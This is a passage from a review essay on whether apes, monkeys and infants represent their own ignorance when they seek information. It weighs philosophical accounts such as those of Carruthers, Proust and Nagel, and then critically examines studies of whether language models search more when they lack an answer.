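In the experiments described so far, the animal looked because it had too little information or might have forgotten what it knew. In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022) gave apes and children enough evidence to make a choice and then contradicted that evidence.

Two boxes with windows each contained a reward, and one reward was larger than the other. The participant first chose the box with the larger reward. The experimenter then turned the boxes 90 degrees to show a second window in each. On consistent trials, the same reward still looked larger. On conflicting trials, magnifying and reducing lenses made the other reward look larger. The participant could then choose again immediately or first look into the boxes from above, where there were no lenses.

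Eighteen apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds took part. Overall, they looked from above more often on conflicting trials than on consistent ones. O'Madagain and colleagues attribute this to the apes and the five-year-olds, since the three-year-olds looked slightly more often on consistent trials. But the first experiment alone did not show a reliable difference between the three groups, and the evidence for such a difference depends on comparing that experiment with a second one.

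In the second experiment, a partner's choice provided the contradiction. The experimenter put a reward into one of two boxes while both participants watched, then turned the boxes so only the partner could see inside. On conflicting trials, the reward had dropped out of sight into a hole in the floor of its box, and the other box already contained an identical reward. The partner therefore chose the box the participant believed was empty. The participant could then look inside before choosing.

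Three- and five-year-olds looked more often when the partner had contradicted them, but the 17 apes did not clearly do so. The apes responded more to conflict in the first experiment than in the second (p = 0.037), while the three-year-olds did the opposite (p < 0.001). The five-year-olds responded to both kinds of conflict.

O'Madagain and colleagues also tested whether the apes were ignoring their partners altogether. They gave participants no information of their own about where the reward was, but let them see that the partner could see it. The apes then followed the partner's choice 63% of the time, reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. The three-year-olds did so 88% of the time and the five-year-olds 91%.

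O'Madagain and colleagues conclude that the apes were paying attention to their partners but that disagreement was not enough to make them doubt what they believed. Another possible reason is that a partner's choice was weak evidence for the apes, which followed it only 63% of the time even when they had nothing else to go on. An ape that had just seen where the food went would have little reason to doubt this because a partner chose differently. The two experiments therefore differ in how strong the contradictory evidence was for the apes, as well as in whether it was social.

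The result with the lenses is harder to explain with some of the rival accounts. The apes could see both rewards through the windows, so they weren't searching for food that was out of sight. Looking in from above also offered the pleasure of seeing food on both consistent and conflicting trials.

Response competition fits the result better. If the first view draws an ape towards one box and the second draws it towards the other, the two tendencies may cancel out and leave it free to look. O'Madagain and colleagues consider a related possibility, that hesitation automatically triggers a search, and reply that the apes would then have searched at random instead of looking into the boxes. But all the participants had practised looking into the boxes from above, and the study excluded those who did not do so during practice. An ape whose reach had stalled might well have looked into the boxes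 because that was the one useful action it had just practised.

The researchers also checked which box participants looked into first. On conflicting trials, participants were more likely to start with the box that the new evidence counted against. If they had been thinking only about the new evidence, their first looks should have been the same on both kinds of trial. The difference is good evidence that they still remembered their earlier belief, although the analysis combined apes with a much larger number of children. It is weaker evidence that they were comparing the reasons for two beliefs, since a participant that returned to the box it had first preferred would show the same pattern.

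### Which explanations survive?

The table compares the five explanations with the main results. "Partly" means that the explanation needs an extra assumption.

| Result | Search until food is seen | Pleasure at seeing food | Response competition | Anxiety | Learned foraging rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More looks when the hiding was out of view | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer looks after a rattle, in apes that can use it | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
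| More looks after a longer wait | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Awkward tubes mainly reduce needless looks | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| More looks for better food, even on seen trials | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing an uninspected tube after finding the rest empty | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Looking to tell banana from cucumber | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| More looks after conflicting views of the food | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

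Generalised search explains the ape results poorly, but it remains a serious explanation for why some monkeys looked when they could have inferred where the food was. Anxiety and learned foraging rules can explain nearly all the results, mainly because nobody has specified how anxious an ape should be or exactly what it has learned. That makes both explanations hard to refute, but the experiments give little support for either.

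Call prefers a single explanation, that the apes knew they could be wrong, to several that each cover part of the evidence. That preference is reasonable, but the apes may instead have weighed the gain from looking against the effort it took. This explanation covers most of the same results and doesn't require the apes to think about being wrong.

An explanation that combines response competition with pleasure is more specific and therefore easier to test. An experimenter could hide the same plain token on every trial and let apes exchange it for a grape on some days and a piece of carrot on others. Pleasure at seeing the token should matter less, because it would look the same every day. If apes still looked more often on grape days, even when they had watched the token being hidden, this explanation would be much harder to defend.

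## Does looking when ignorant require representing one's ignorance?

Looking when ignorant probably doesn't require representing one's ignorance, although several philosophers now think that an internal signal of ignorance drives the looking. Even if apes look as flexibly as Call believes, and neither habit nor response competition explains it, we would still need to know what mental state makes them look. It could be a thought about their own knowledge, a question about the food, or something simpler than either.

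Carruthers and Williams think the looking is prompted by a question about the food. They accept that monkeys and apes control their own behaviour flexibly, and they don't try to reduce the looking to learned associations. Their doubts that the animals represent their own ignorance come from research on how people make similar decisions.

### Control without a thought about it

Psychologists who study people usually define metacognition as thinking about thinking, and Carruthers and Williams keep to that definition. On their view, one process can control another without being about it. Attention controls what we see, for example, but someone who attends to a bird is not thereby thinking about their own eyesight. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, a commentary on Smith and colleagues, Carruthers complains that researchers conflate deliberate control with representing one's own mind, and recommends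 studying the two separately.

Carruthers and Williams grant that an animal could represent its own mental state without having a concept of that state. They compare this to someone in a forest who sees a shadowy shape, which is in fact a bear, and thinks "that might be dangerous". The thought is about a bear, but the person hasn't recognised it as one. An animal might similarly represent its own ignorance without recognising it as ignorance. In 2019, Carruthers and Williams saw no need to assume that animals represent their ignorance even in this way.

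### From a failed memory search to a question

Their account of a monkey that looks before choosing between two places has four steps:

1. The monkey wants the food and searches its memory for the location, but doesn't find it.
2. The failure triggers a motivating state, rather like an emotion, whose content is a question: where the food is, or whether it is in A or B.
3. This state activates movements that evolution or learning has linked to getting answers, such as approaching and looking. It can also prompt the monkey to plan how to get an answer.
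4. The state lasts until the monkey acquires a belief that answers the question, such as that the food is in B, or until a stronger motive takes over.

On a non-metacognitive account, the monkey's ignorance causes the question, but nothing in the monkey represents that ignorance. On a metacognitive account, the monkey believes that it doesn't know where the food is and wants to know. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) quotes a comparison that Carruthers made in 2018. Fear makes an animal run away, which normally makes it safe, but the animal doesn't have to represent safety. Curiosity could likewise lead to knowledge without the animal having to represent knowledge.

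People who look before choosing would say they looked because they didn't know the answer. Carruthers and Williams reply that people are poor at identifying which of their mental states caused an action. They add that infants probably start out with concepts of thinking and wanting but not of curiosity, so people learn to describe curiosity as wanting to know something. This explains how the reports could be wrong, but it is not evidence that they are.

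The behaviour of animals and infants is better evidence for the account. Pigeons and monkeys will give up part of a reward to find out sooner whether a reward is coming, even though they can't affect the outcome. Ten-month-old infants who have seen an object apparently pass through a wall will bang it on a surface when they get hold of it, and those who have seen it apparently float will drop it repeatedly. Carruthers and Williams argue that nobody attributes metacognition to such young infants, so their behaviour is better explained by a question about the object.

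That argument depends a good deal on what other researchers have claimed. Goupil and Kouider had already claimed in 2016 that 12-month-olds have metacognition. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, review research on animals that give something up for useless information, and consider the mechanisms behind curiosity still unsettled.

Carruthers and Williams also argue that if monkeys had metacognition, humans should be much better at it than they are. Humans depend heavily on learning from one another, so natural selection should have strongly favoured improvements in any such ability. Yet people judge their own knowledge with only modest accuracy, and children are slow to learn to do so. This is some evidence against an ancient ability to make explicit judgements about one's own knowledge, but little evidence against a simpler signal that makes an animal look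 and that people might be unable to report.

If all mammals and birds have questioning states, the poor results with capuchins need explaining. Carruthers and Williams suggest that capuchins solve problems by trying everything quickly, while macaques are more cautious. This fits the finding that some capuchins searched whether or not they had seen the item being hidden. But a difference in style could explain almost any failure, so the capuchin results don't provide much support for the theory.

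### Testing people with two tasks at once

Carruthers and Williams propose an experiment in which people do a task that sometimes requires them to seek information. One group would also judge how confident they were about something, while another would do an equally difficult second task that didn't involve judging their own knowledge. If seeking information uses metacognition, the confidence judgements should interfere with it more than the other task does. Carruthers and Williams predict no difference. A simpler version would test whether people who are good at judging their confidence also seek information well.

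They had already worked with Nicholson and others on a similar study of declining hard trials. Autistic and non-autistic adults did a task modelled on those used with monkeys, and also gave explicit confidence judgements. In both groups, performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. The autistic adults did as well as the non-autistic adults on the monkey-style task but worse on the explicit judgements. People who were better at working out what others think also made better confidence judgements, but did no better on the monkey-style task.

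These results make it less likely that declining a hard trial uses the same ability as a considered judgement about one's own knowledge. Declining could still use metacognition, since people could have two separate metacognitive abilities, as Carruthers and Williams acknowledge. The proposed experiment on seeking information would have the same problem. If the second task caused no extra interference, looking might be first-order, or it might depend on a kind of metacognition that explicit judgements don't use.

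### Monitoring without concepts

The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019) that metacognition doesn't require higher-order thoughts. She calls it procedural metacognition when a subject monitors and controls its own cognitive activity without concepts of mental states.

The mechanism she describes depends more on how a mental task is going than on what the task is about. When someone tries to remember a name, the brain registers cues such as how quickly an answer comes and how many alternatives come with it. It has learned from past successes and failures which cues predict a correct answer. The cues produce a feeling, such as confidence or uncertainty, which the person uses to decide whether to answer. Similarly, an ape outside a tube could feel uncertain, and therefore look, if the location of the food came to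 mind slowly or weakly.

Proust agrees with much of the questioning account, including that an animal can seek information without a concept of knowledge, but she objects that the account includes control without monitoring. She asks whether a curious animal only registers that it lacks an answer, or compares its level of uncertainty with a threshold. If it does the latter, she thinks basic questioning may be procedural metacognition under another name.

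The results with apes and monkeys favour a graded state. Call's apes looked more after longer waits, and Brady and Hampton's macaques brightened a picture less often the more accurately they could classify it. But the graded state could be a memory or an impression of the picture that varies in strength, with nothing monitoring it.

Proust's main evidence against this simpler possibility comes from infants. Goupil and Kouider hid a toy in one of two boxes and had 12- and 18-month-olds point to a box after a delay. The infants then searched the box, but the toy was in a pocket they couldn't reach, so the researchers could measure how long they persisted. Persistence depended on whether the infant had chosen correctly as well as on the delay. Proust argues that if it depended only on the strength of memory, it should vary only with the delay.

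This argument assumes that all memories are equally strong after the same delay, which is unlikely. An infant might have paid close attention to one hiding and been distracted during another. The stronger memory would then lead the infant both to choose correctly and to search for longer, without the infant monitoring its memory.

Proust also cites recordings from rats by Kepecs and colleagues. The rats identified the main smell in a mixture, then could either wait several seconds for a reward or give up and start a new trial. About 20% of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, predicted whether a choice had been correct. The same mixture could lead to a correct choice on one trial and a wrong one on another, so the rats weren't just responding to how often that smell had led to a reward. This is stronger evidence of a signal that tracks accuracy.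 However, the rats got the reward by choosing correctly, so the signal might be about the chance of a reward rather than the rat's own decision.

Carruthers objects that Proust's definition makes metacognition trivial, because the brain also predicts and corrects limb movements, and nobody calls that metacognition. Proust replies that these corrections happen automatically, whereas metacognition produces conscious feelings that the animal can act on or ignore. Metacognition also serves a cognitive aim, such as remembering or finding out, whereas an animal about to jump normally needs to know whether it can jump, rather than whether it knows enough to jump.

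This reply answers the objection, but it makes procedural metacognition harder to demonstrate. Proust argues that animals probably have such feelings, because their brains have structures similar to those humans use for metacognition, and because weighing confidence against reward seems to require a common measure. Looking is not by itself evidence of feelings, since the robot with one memory slot presumably wouldn't have any.

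Proust thinks that people use their concepts to interpret their metacognitive feelings. If the feelings that guide decisions to decline a trial also inform confidence judgements, performance on the two tasks should be at least somewhat correlated. The near-zero correlation in Nicholson's study is therefore also some evidence against Proust's view, though not against every version of it.

### A signal for "unknown"

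Carruthers and his coauthor on the 2019 critique have both since accepted a limited form of metacognition in animals. Carruthers had already changed his account in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), which first appeared online in 2021. He still argues that animals can be curious without any conception of minds, but now thinks metacognitive accounts of curiosity are partly right.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, a philosophical manuscript that builds on his work, explains the change using a common model of how brains make judgements. Different groups of neurons represent different possibilities, and each group's activity builds up as evidence for its possibility arrives. The groups also suppress one another, and the first to reach a threshold determines the judgement. Suppose a female chimpanzee hears the top-ranking male threaten an adolescent. The neurons for "the top male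 will win" quickly reach the threshold, and she loses interest. If the second-ranking male threatens the top male instead, both groups may stay below the threshold, and she looks up to see what happens.

In Carruthers's original version, this failure to reach a threshold was enough to make the animal curious. But curiosity often starts almost immediately, before it is clear that none of the groups will reach the threshold. Carruthers therefore added another group of neurons that becomes active when no other group is winning. If this new group reaches the threshold first, the animal becomes curious. A similar model explains how people quickly decide that a string of letters is not a word.

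Nagel describes a second reason for the change. Animals learn new ways of satisfying their curiosity, which requires some reward when they succeed. The brain must therefore register that learning has taken place. Carruthers now includes signals with the contents "not known" and "learning is happening".

In the 2019 account, a missing memory caused the monkey to look, but nothing in the monkey represented that the memory was missing. In the new account, the monkey has a signal that represents its ignorance. Carruthers calls this "model-free" metacognition because it doesn't require even a simple model of any mind. The monkey represents its ignorance without representing it *as* ignorance, like the person who thinks about a bear without recognising it. The signal is part of a process in the monkey's brain and may only start and sustain curiosity.

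Carruthers still denies that the animal needs a concept of knowledge or a thought about itself. He and Williams also still deny that the usual animal tests show the kind of metacognition people use when they judge what they know. They allow one other model-free form of metacognition, in which an animal uses a signal of its current mental effort to decide how much effort to make.

This is a real concession, but the tube task can't distinguish the two accounts. The builder of the one-slot robot could add a light that came on when the slot was empty and make the robot look whenever the light was on. The light would signal ignorance, but the robot would look on the same trials as before. Evidence for such a signal in animals would have to come from timing or brain recordings. The manuscript's main evidence comes from models of how people reject non-words, which makes the proposal plausible for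 animals but doesn't confirm it.

The revised account is now close to Proust's. In a 2023 paper, Goupil and Proust proposed that curiosity is a metacognitive feeling produced by signals that the animal needs information. *The Motoric Theory* accepts that similar signals exist but not that a *feeling* explains the behaviour, and it doubts that such feelings are as widespread among animals as curiosity is.

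The manuscript also no longer relies on the question, which was central to the earlier account. A simple question is either answered or not, but a young rat in a new maze becomes less curious gradually as it learns its way around. The manuscript therefore proposes that the ignorance signal directly activates movements such as approaching, sniffing and looking, and that these movements seem attractive to the animal. As the rat learns, the signal and the urge to explore both weaken.

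Applied to the tubes, this resembles response competition, except that ignorance actively strengthens the urge to look.

### Does a curious animal want to know?

Nagel thinks that curiosity aims at knowledge, even in animals that have no concept of it. She compares curiosity with thirst. Neurons in the brain detect changes in the concentration of salts, but the purpose of thirst is to keep the whole body hydrated, and a thirsty animal doesn't need to know anything about hydration. Nagel thinks surprise has the same role in curiosity as the concentration of salts has in thirst. Surprise usually means the animal is learning something, so an animal that finds surprise rewarding will tend to gain knowledge.

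Nagel also criticises Carruthers for wavering over whether curiosity aims at knowledge or only at belief. An ape that mistook a pebble in a tube for a grape would stop looking, so a false belief can end a search. But looking would be of little use to apes if it usually gave them false beliefs. She argues that the purpose of curiosity may therefore differ from what ends it. This seems right, but curiosity can have a purpose that the ape doesn't represent, so the argument doesn't settle whether the ape represents its ignorance.

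Haziza (2022) goes further in *Curious to Know*, arguing that curiosity is a desire to come to know something for its own sake, though other desires may outweigh it. Part of the evidence is linguistic, since it sounds contradictory to say that you are curious why dogs bark but have no desire to know why.

The linguistic evidence is not very helpful for deciding whether apes represent their own ignorance. It shows how speakers connect the words "curious" and "know", and Carruthers and Williams already expect people to describe curiosity in terms of knowledge, whatever curiosity really is.

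Haziza's other argument applies directly to animals. Haziza thinks an agent can desire something if it can reliably detect whether that thing is the case and acts in ways that reliably bring it about. Both sides agree that a curious animal can somehow detect whether it has the information and act to get it when it doesn't. So by Haziza's standard, an animal can want to know without having a concept of knowledge.

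The standard is very generous. If the one-slot robot counts as an agent, it wants to know where the food is, because it detects an empty slot and fills it by looking. If we accept that conclusion, "wanting to know" implies no more than selective looking already does. Haziza has a good reply to the claim that wanting to know is too sophisticated for animals, but makes the desire easier to attribute by lowering the requirements for having it.

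Any theory of curiosity is also difficult to apply to the tube task. On Haziza's account, someone who wants to know whether a pharmacy is open only because they need medicine isn't curious. An ape that looks into a tube only to get a grape is in much the same position. Nagel likewise separates curiosity from a practical search for food, while Carruthers and Williams think similar questioning states drive both. The chimpanzees in Uganda that looked into a bowl when they had no choice to make may have been curious in Haziza's sense, but most of the apes in this report had a practical reason to look.

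### Seeing and knowing

Call and Carpenter worried that apes might keep track of what they have *seen* rather than what they *know*. This can be tested in cases where an ape has seen something but forgotten it, or knows something without having seen it.

Apes looked more after longer waits even when they had always seen the food being hidden, and some looked less when a rattle or visibly empty cups revealed its location. The rattle result is fragile, but together these findings suggest that apes' looking depends on whether they currently have the information, not just on whether they once saw the food. Monkeys that looked when they could have inferred the food's location by exclusion are a possible exception.

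The explanation behind this worry is also not clearly simpler. If seeing the food leaves a memory of where it is, and the ape looks when it has no such memory, every state involved is first-order. But if the ape thinks "I haven't seen where it went", it is thinking about its own perception, which is a higher-order thought even if the ape has no concept of knowledge. Carruthers and Williams include seeing among the concepts that human infants probably start with, so the possibility isn't far-fetched, at least for a child. None of the looking experiments shows that apes have this thought.

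### Three claims about an animal that looks

"The ape knows that it doesn't know" can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the ape's behaviour depends on its ignorance. A stronger claim is that an internal signal of ignorance drives the behaviour. The strongest is that the ape thinks of itself as ignorant.

| Position | Behaviour depends on ignorance | A signal of ignorance drives it | The animal thinks of itself as ignorant |
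|---|---|---|---|
| Carruthers and Williams, 2019 | Yes | No | Not needed |
| Carruthers's revised account | Yes | Yes, without a model of any mind | Not needed |
| *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* | Yes | Yes, and it directly prompts movements | Not needed |
| Proust | Yes | Yes, through a feeling of uncertainty | Not needed |
| Nagel | Yes | Partly, since surprise marks a gain in knowledge | Not needed |
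| Haziza | Yes | Yes, in that the animal detects what it knows | Not needed, though it can want to know |

Most of the dispute is therefore about the middle claim, and some of it is about whether to call such a signal metacognition. Someone needs the strongest claim only if they think that curiosity requires a concept of knowledge and that apes are curious in this sense.

Selective looking is good evidence for the weakest claim. The rat recordings give some support to the middle one, although the rats in that task could not look for more information. If the same signal were found to guide several kinds of behaviour, such as looking, declining a test and asking for help, it would be harder to argue that it only triggers looking. Even then, the animal might use the signal without thinking of itself as ignorant.

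## Do language models search more when they lack the answer?

Most tested models search more often when they lack the answer, but the difference ranges from almost nothing to about 90 percentage points. The largest differences come from a test in which the questions a model can't answer also look different from the ones it can.

### How a model comes to search

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything in the input so far. For an agent with a search tool, the input includes the tool's name and description. According to *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), the model calls a tool by writing its name and the details of the request in a set format. After the result comes back, the model continues writing and may search again or answer.

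Whether the model searches therefore depends on whether its next tokens begin a tool call or an answer. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measure how strongly a model leans towards a call:

**P(call) = p(tool token) / (p(tool token) + p(best other token))**

The tool token opens a tool call, and the best other token is the most likely alternative. If their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, P(call) is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, and a model that always writes the most likely token will search. This procedure does not separately check whether the model knows the answer, although training may make the probabilities depend on whether it does.

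Developers can influence whether a model searches, both through training and through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared these two influences by giving three OpenAI models the same 1,000 messages from real users, then repeating the test after giving each model the others' instructions about searching. The table shows how many of the messages led to a search.

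| Model | GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched a quarter less, but still more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. So most of the difference in searching came from the models themselves. The instructions were reconstructed by outsiders and may have been incomplete.

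### Textbook questions and news

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) built a test of 400 multiple-choice questions that resembles the tube task. Half are about widely known facts, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half are about details from news articles published on 17 or 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as the researchers know, the models' training data ended before then. Models can also answer "not enough information" to any question.

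Five commercial models from 2024 and 2025 each answered the questions once with its own company's search tool and once without it. A selective model should search for the news questions and answer the textbook questions directly. The table shows the results with the search tool for four of the models.

| Model | Searched, news | Searched, textbook | Selectivity | Net Awareness Score | Knowledge Integrity Score |
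|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 91.5% | 1.0% | 90.5 points | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90.0% | 1.0% | 89.0 points | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63.9% | 11.0% | 52.9 points | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 20.4% | 0.0% | 20.4 points | −0.51 | 0.80 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on only 2 of the 200 textbook questions. The fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is missing because the researchers' program recorded a search every time the model responded, whether or not it had searched.

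The last two columns are Pathirage and Srijomkwan's own scores, which both run from −1 to 1. The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions:

**(aware responses − unaware responses) / number of news questions**

With a search tool, a response is aware if the model searched and then answered correctly. It is unaware if the model didn't search, unless the model answered correctly and gave a reason that matched the facts. Such answers are neutral, and so are searches that ended in a wrong answer or none. The Knowledge Integrity Score covers the textbook questions:

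**(confident correct responses − wasteful responses) / number of textbook questions**

Here a response is confident and correct if the model chose the right answer without searching and gave a reason that matched the facts. It is wasteful if the model searched or declined.

Another language model judged the reasons, and the researchers didn't compare its verdicts with human ones. When they left the reasons out, the Knowledge Integrity Scores of GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Small rose from 0.76–0.80 to 0.97–0.99. The judge's verdicts therefore accounted for nearly all of the apparent shortfall. Selectivity is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the judge.

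Mistral Small did badly on the news questions. It searched on only 39 of the 191 it completed, and got 38 of those right. On 90 of the other 152, it declined to answer although it had a tool that could have found the answer, like an animal that skips a trial when it could have looked into the tube.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan think Mistral Small may have noticed that it lacked the answer but not acted on this. They also suggest that it might decline often in general, but this is unlikely, because without the search tool it declined at most 0.5% of the textbook questions. The declines might also have been errors in the procedure, because in the run with search, a second call to the model converted its text into a choice without including the question. But Mistral Small declined 43% of the news questions in the run without search, which had no second call, and 47% in the run with search, so most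 of the declines were probably genuine. Researchers have separately examined models' activations to study whether they register such gaps internally.

The figures for Claude 3.5 Haiku are much less reliable. It apparently searched on 124 news questions but declined to answer 79 of them. In 31 of those refusals, its explanation mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date, so the search results may never have reached the final answer. The researchers counted a search whenever the response had more than one block of content, without confirming that the model had searched. They didn't check the other models' search indicators against the original responses either, though the indicators for GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Small looked plausible from the code.

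The models also received different prompts. The researchers meant to tell all of them to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know. Because of a coding error, GPT-5 mini never received this instruction, while Grok 4 Fast received it along with an irrelevant sentence about invoices. GPT-5 mini was just as selective as Grok 4 Fast, so a model can evidently be selective without the instruction.

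Each model saw each question only once in each condition, so the study can't show how much a model's choices vary from run to run. This hardly matters for a difference of 90 points over 400 questions, but it makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

### Did the wording give the news questions away?

Of the 200 news questions, 117 (58%) contained a word or date that pointed to the present, such as "recent", "latest" or "2025", compared with only one of the textbook questions. A model could therefore do well by searching whenever a question contained one.

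| Model | Searched, time word | Searched, no time word | Net Awareness, time word | Net Awareness, no time word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | −0.28 | −0.81 |

The screen in the tube task creates the same problem, because it appears only on unseen trials.

Time words can't explain most of the result for GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast. If we compare only the news questions without a time word with the textbook questions, selectivity is still about 81 points for GPT-5 mini and 76 for Grok 4 Fast. For Mistral Small it falls to about 2 points, so nearly all of its searching depended on time words.

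The remaining news questions may have been recognisable as news in other ways. A language model wrote each of them from a single fact in an article. It wrote the textbook questions from themes of one or two words, and had to avoid anything that would change over time. A question about a particular company's share price looks like news even without a date. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also call their search for time words crude, and they ran it only after the experiment.

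A model can reasonably treat a time word as a cue to search. If its training ended in the summer of 2025 and the question is about that November, it has good reason to look up the answer, just as people do when they realise that something happened while they were away. But a model can follow this rule without checking what it knows, so it would also search for a recent fact it already knew. To test this, researchers could add dates to textbook questions whose answers haven't changed, and remove dates from news questions that stay clear without them. If models searched more often when a question included a date, they would be reacting to the wording.

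Some of the news questions were also poor equivalents of unseen trials. Without a search tool, the models were right on 69% to 79% of the news questions they attempted, compared with 25% for random guessing. For example, a model could guess which precious metal is likely to fall by a given number of rupees. Other questions could not be answered even with a search, because they referred to "the article" without naming it. The answer key was wrong for at least one question, listing 18 November 2025 as a Sunday when it was a Tuesday. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched and then declined to answer on 12% of the news questions, and faulty questions probably account for some of these cases.

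### A date is the same for every model

Even without the time words, the design would have a deeper problem. In the tube task, two apes facing the same tubes should behave differently if only one of them saw the food being hidden.

The test separates its questions by publication date, and the split is the same for all five models. Every model should have known the textbook facts but not the news, and each answered at least 98.5% of the textbook questions correctly without searching. A developer could therefore train a model to search for news and answer textbook questions directly, and it would do very well on this test regardless of what it knew. The instruction that most of the models received comes close to stating this rule.

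The rule would fail with old but obscure facts, which some models have learned and others haven't. Researchers can't tell from a question about a minor nineteenth-century treaty whether a particular model can answer it, so they have to find out what each model knows.

### Finding out what a model knows

The usual way to test whether a model lacks the answer is to run it without tools, as Wu and colleagues did. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) labels a task as needing a tool if the model fails it without one. Cheng and colleagues ask each question ten times, with some randomness in the model's output, and count the answer as known only if the model is right every time.

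Requiring a model to answer correctly ten times in a row, rather than once, nearly eliminates lucky guesses, but it also excludes some questions the model usually gets right. A model that picks at random on a yes-or-no question will pass a single attempt half the time, but it will pass ten in a row only about once in a thousand (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). A model that is right 95% of the time will pass all ten attempts only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In the other 40% of cases, a decision to answer directly would count as a missed search, even though the model would usually have been right.

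Cheng and colleagues tested four small open models on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common human misconceptions, and on 4,000 arithmetic problems. The models could use a search tool for the questions and a calculator for the arithmetic. The researchers' counts give the following rates:

| Model | Searched, answer not known | Searched, answer known | Selectivity, searching | Selectivity, calculator |
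|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 17.9% | 14.2 points | 31.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.2% | 33.7% | 6.5 points | 15.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 20.7% | 22.3 points | 11.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.1% | 17.5% | 8.6 points | −6.1 points |

All four models searched somewhat more often when they needed to, but in more than half of those cases they didn't search. Llama-3.2-3B used the calculator *less* often on problems it couldn't reliably solve than on ones it could.

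These differences are far smaller than GPT-5 mini's 90 points, but these models are also much smaller, so the fairer sorting of questions may explain only part of the gap. TruthfulQA is also an unusually hard test of selectivity, because a model that has learned a common misconception has a wrong answer rather than none. It may have no more reason to search than the ape that mistook a pebble for a grape.

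Knowledge labels don't completely solve the wording problem either. Questions that a model can't answer may tend to be longer or more technical, and the model could react to that. A better test would give two models the same questions, including some that only the first can answer and some that only the second can. If each model searched more on the questions it couldn't answer, neither the wording nor one model's general tendency to search could explain the result. Cheng and colleagues found that the models differed considerably in which questions they could answer, so there should be enough questions for such a test.

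*Search2Skill* (Ye, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference in search rates for four models in the Qwen3 family, including Qwen3-8B. The models could either answer difficult science questions directly or search for missing knowledge. They searched 27 to 36 points more often on questions they eventually got wrong than on those they got right. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models have a useful but imperfect sense of what they can do.

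This result is hard to interpret because Ye and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the final answer was correct, and a search could have changed that answer. Suppose a model can answer 100 questions without searching and can't answer another 100. It searches on 20% of the first group and 60% of the second, so its selectivity is 40 points. If half the searches in the second group succeed, 30 of those questions end up among the correct answers. The model has then searched on 50 of its 130 correct answers (38%) and 30 of its 70 wrong ones (43%), so the measured difference is about 4 points instead of 40.

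Misleading searches have the opposite effect. Suppose the model searches on 40% of the questions it could have answered without searching and 40% of those it couldn't, so it isn't selective. If a quarter of its searches on the first group lead it to a wrong answer, and no search helps on the second, it will have searched on 33% of the questions it got right and 45% of those it got wrong. The reported 27 to 36 points could therefore be too low or too high. Running the model again without tools would show which.

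Ye and colleagues also tested whether the models knew what they were missing, which the capuchins with the two-level cups apparently didn't. When a model had searched and still answered wrongly, it named the ability it thought it lacked, and a stronger Qwen model diagnosed the gap independently from the model's attempts and the correct solution. The two agreed on about 14% of all questions on average. The models could therefore sometimes identify what they lacked, as judged by another model from the same company.

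Some questions that a model can't answer also can't be answered by searching. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) covers such questions, for which searching more is not a sign of better judgement.

### How selective are models released in 2026?

Amani and colleagues also gave their 1,000 user messages to models from four companies, all released between February and May 2026. Another language model rated how factual the answers were on a scale up to 5. When a model chose to search, the researchers also had it answer the same message with search turned off.

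| Model | Messages searched | Factuality without search, where it chose to search | Factuality where it chose not to search | Factuality with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.97 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.85 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 4.42 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 4.36 | 3.29 |

All four models tended to search on messages they would have answered less well without search, by about one point in each case. This is good evidence that searching is related to need, because the comparison uses each model's own answers without search. The pattern held for a model that searched on 14% of messages and for one that searched on 83%, so how often a model searches is a poor measure of how well it chooses when to search. Similarly, raising the apparatus made the macaques look less often but did not make them much more selective.

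The model's ratings are rough, coming within one point of human ones only 67% to 77% of the time. The messages also weren't matched for wording or topic. Amani and colleagues found that travel questions led to searches more often than health questions did in a large set of real ChatGPT conversations. This may be because travel questions more often need current information, or because the model has learned to search when asked about certain topics.

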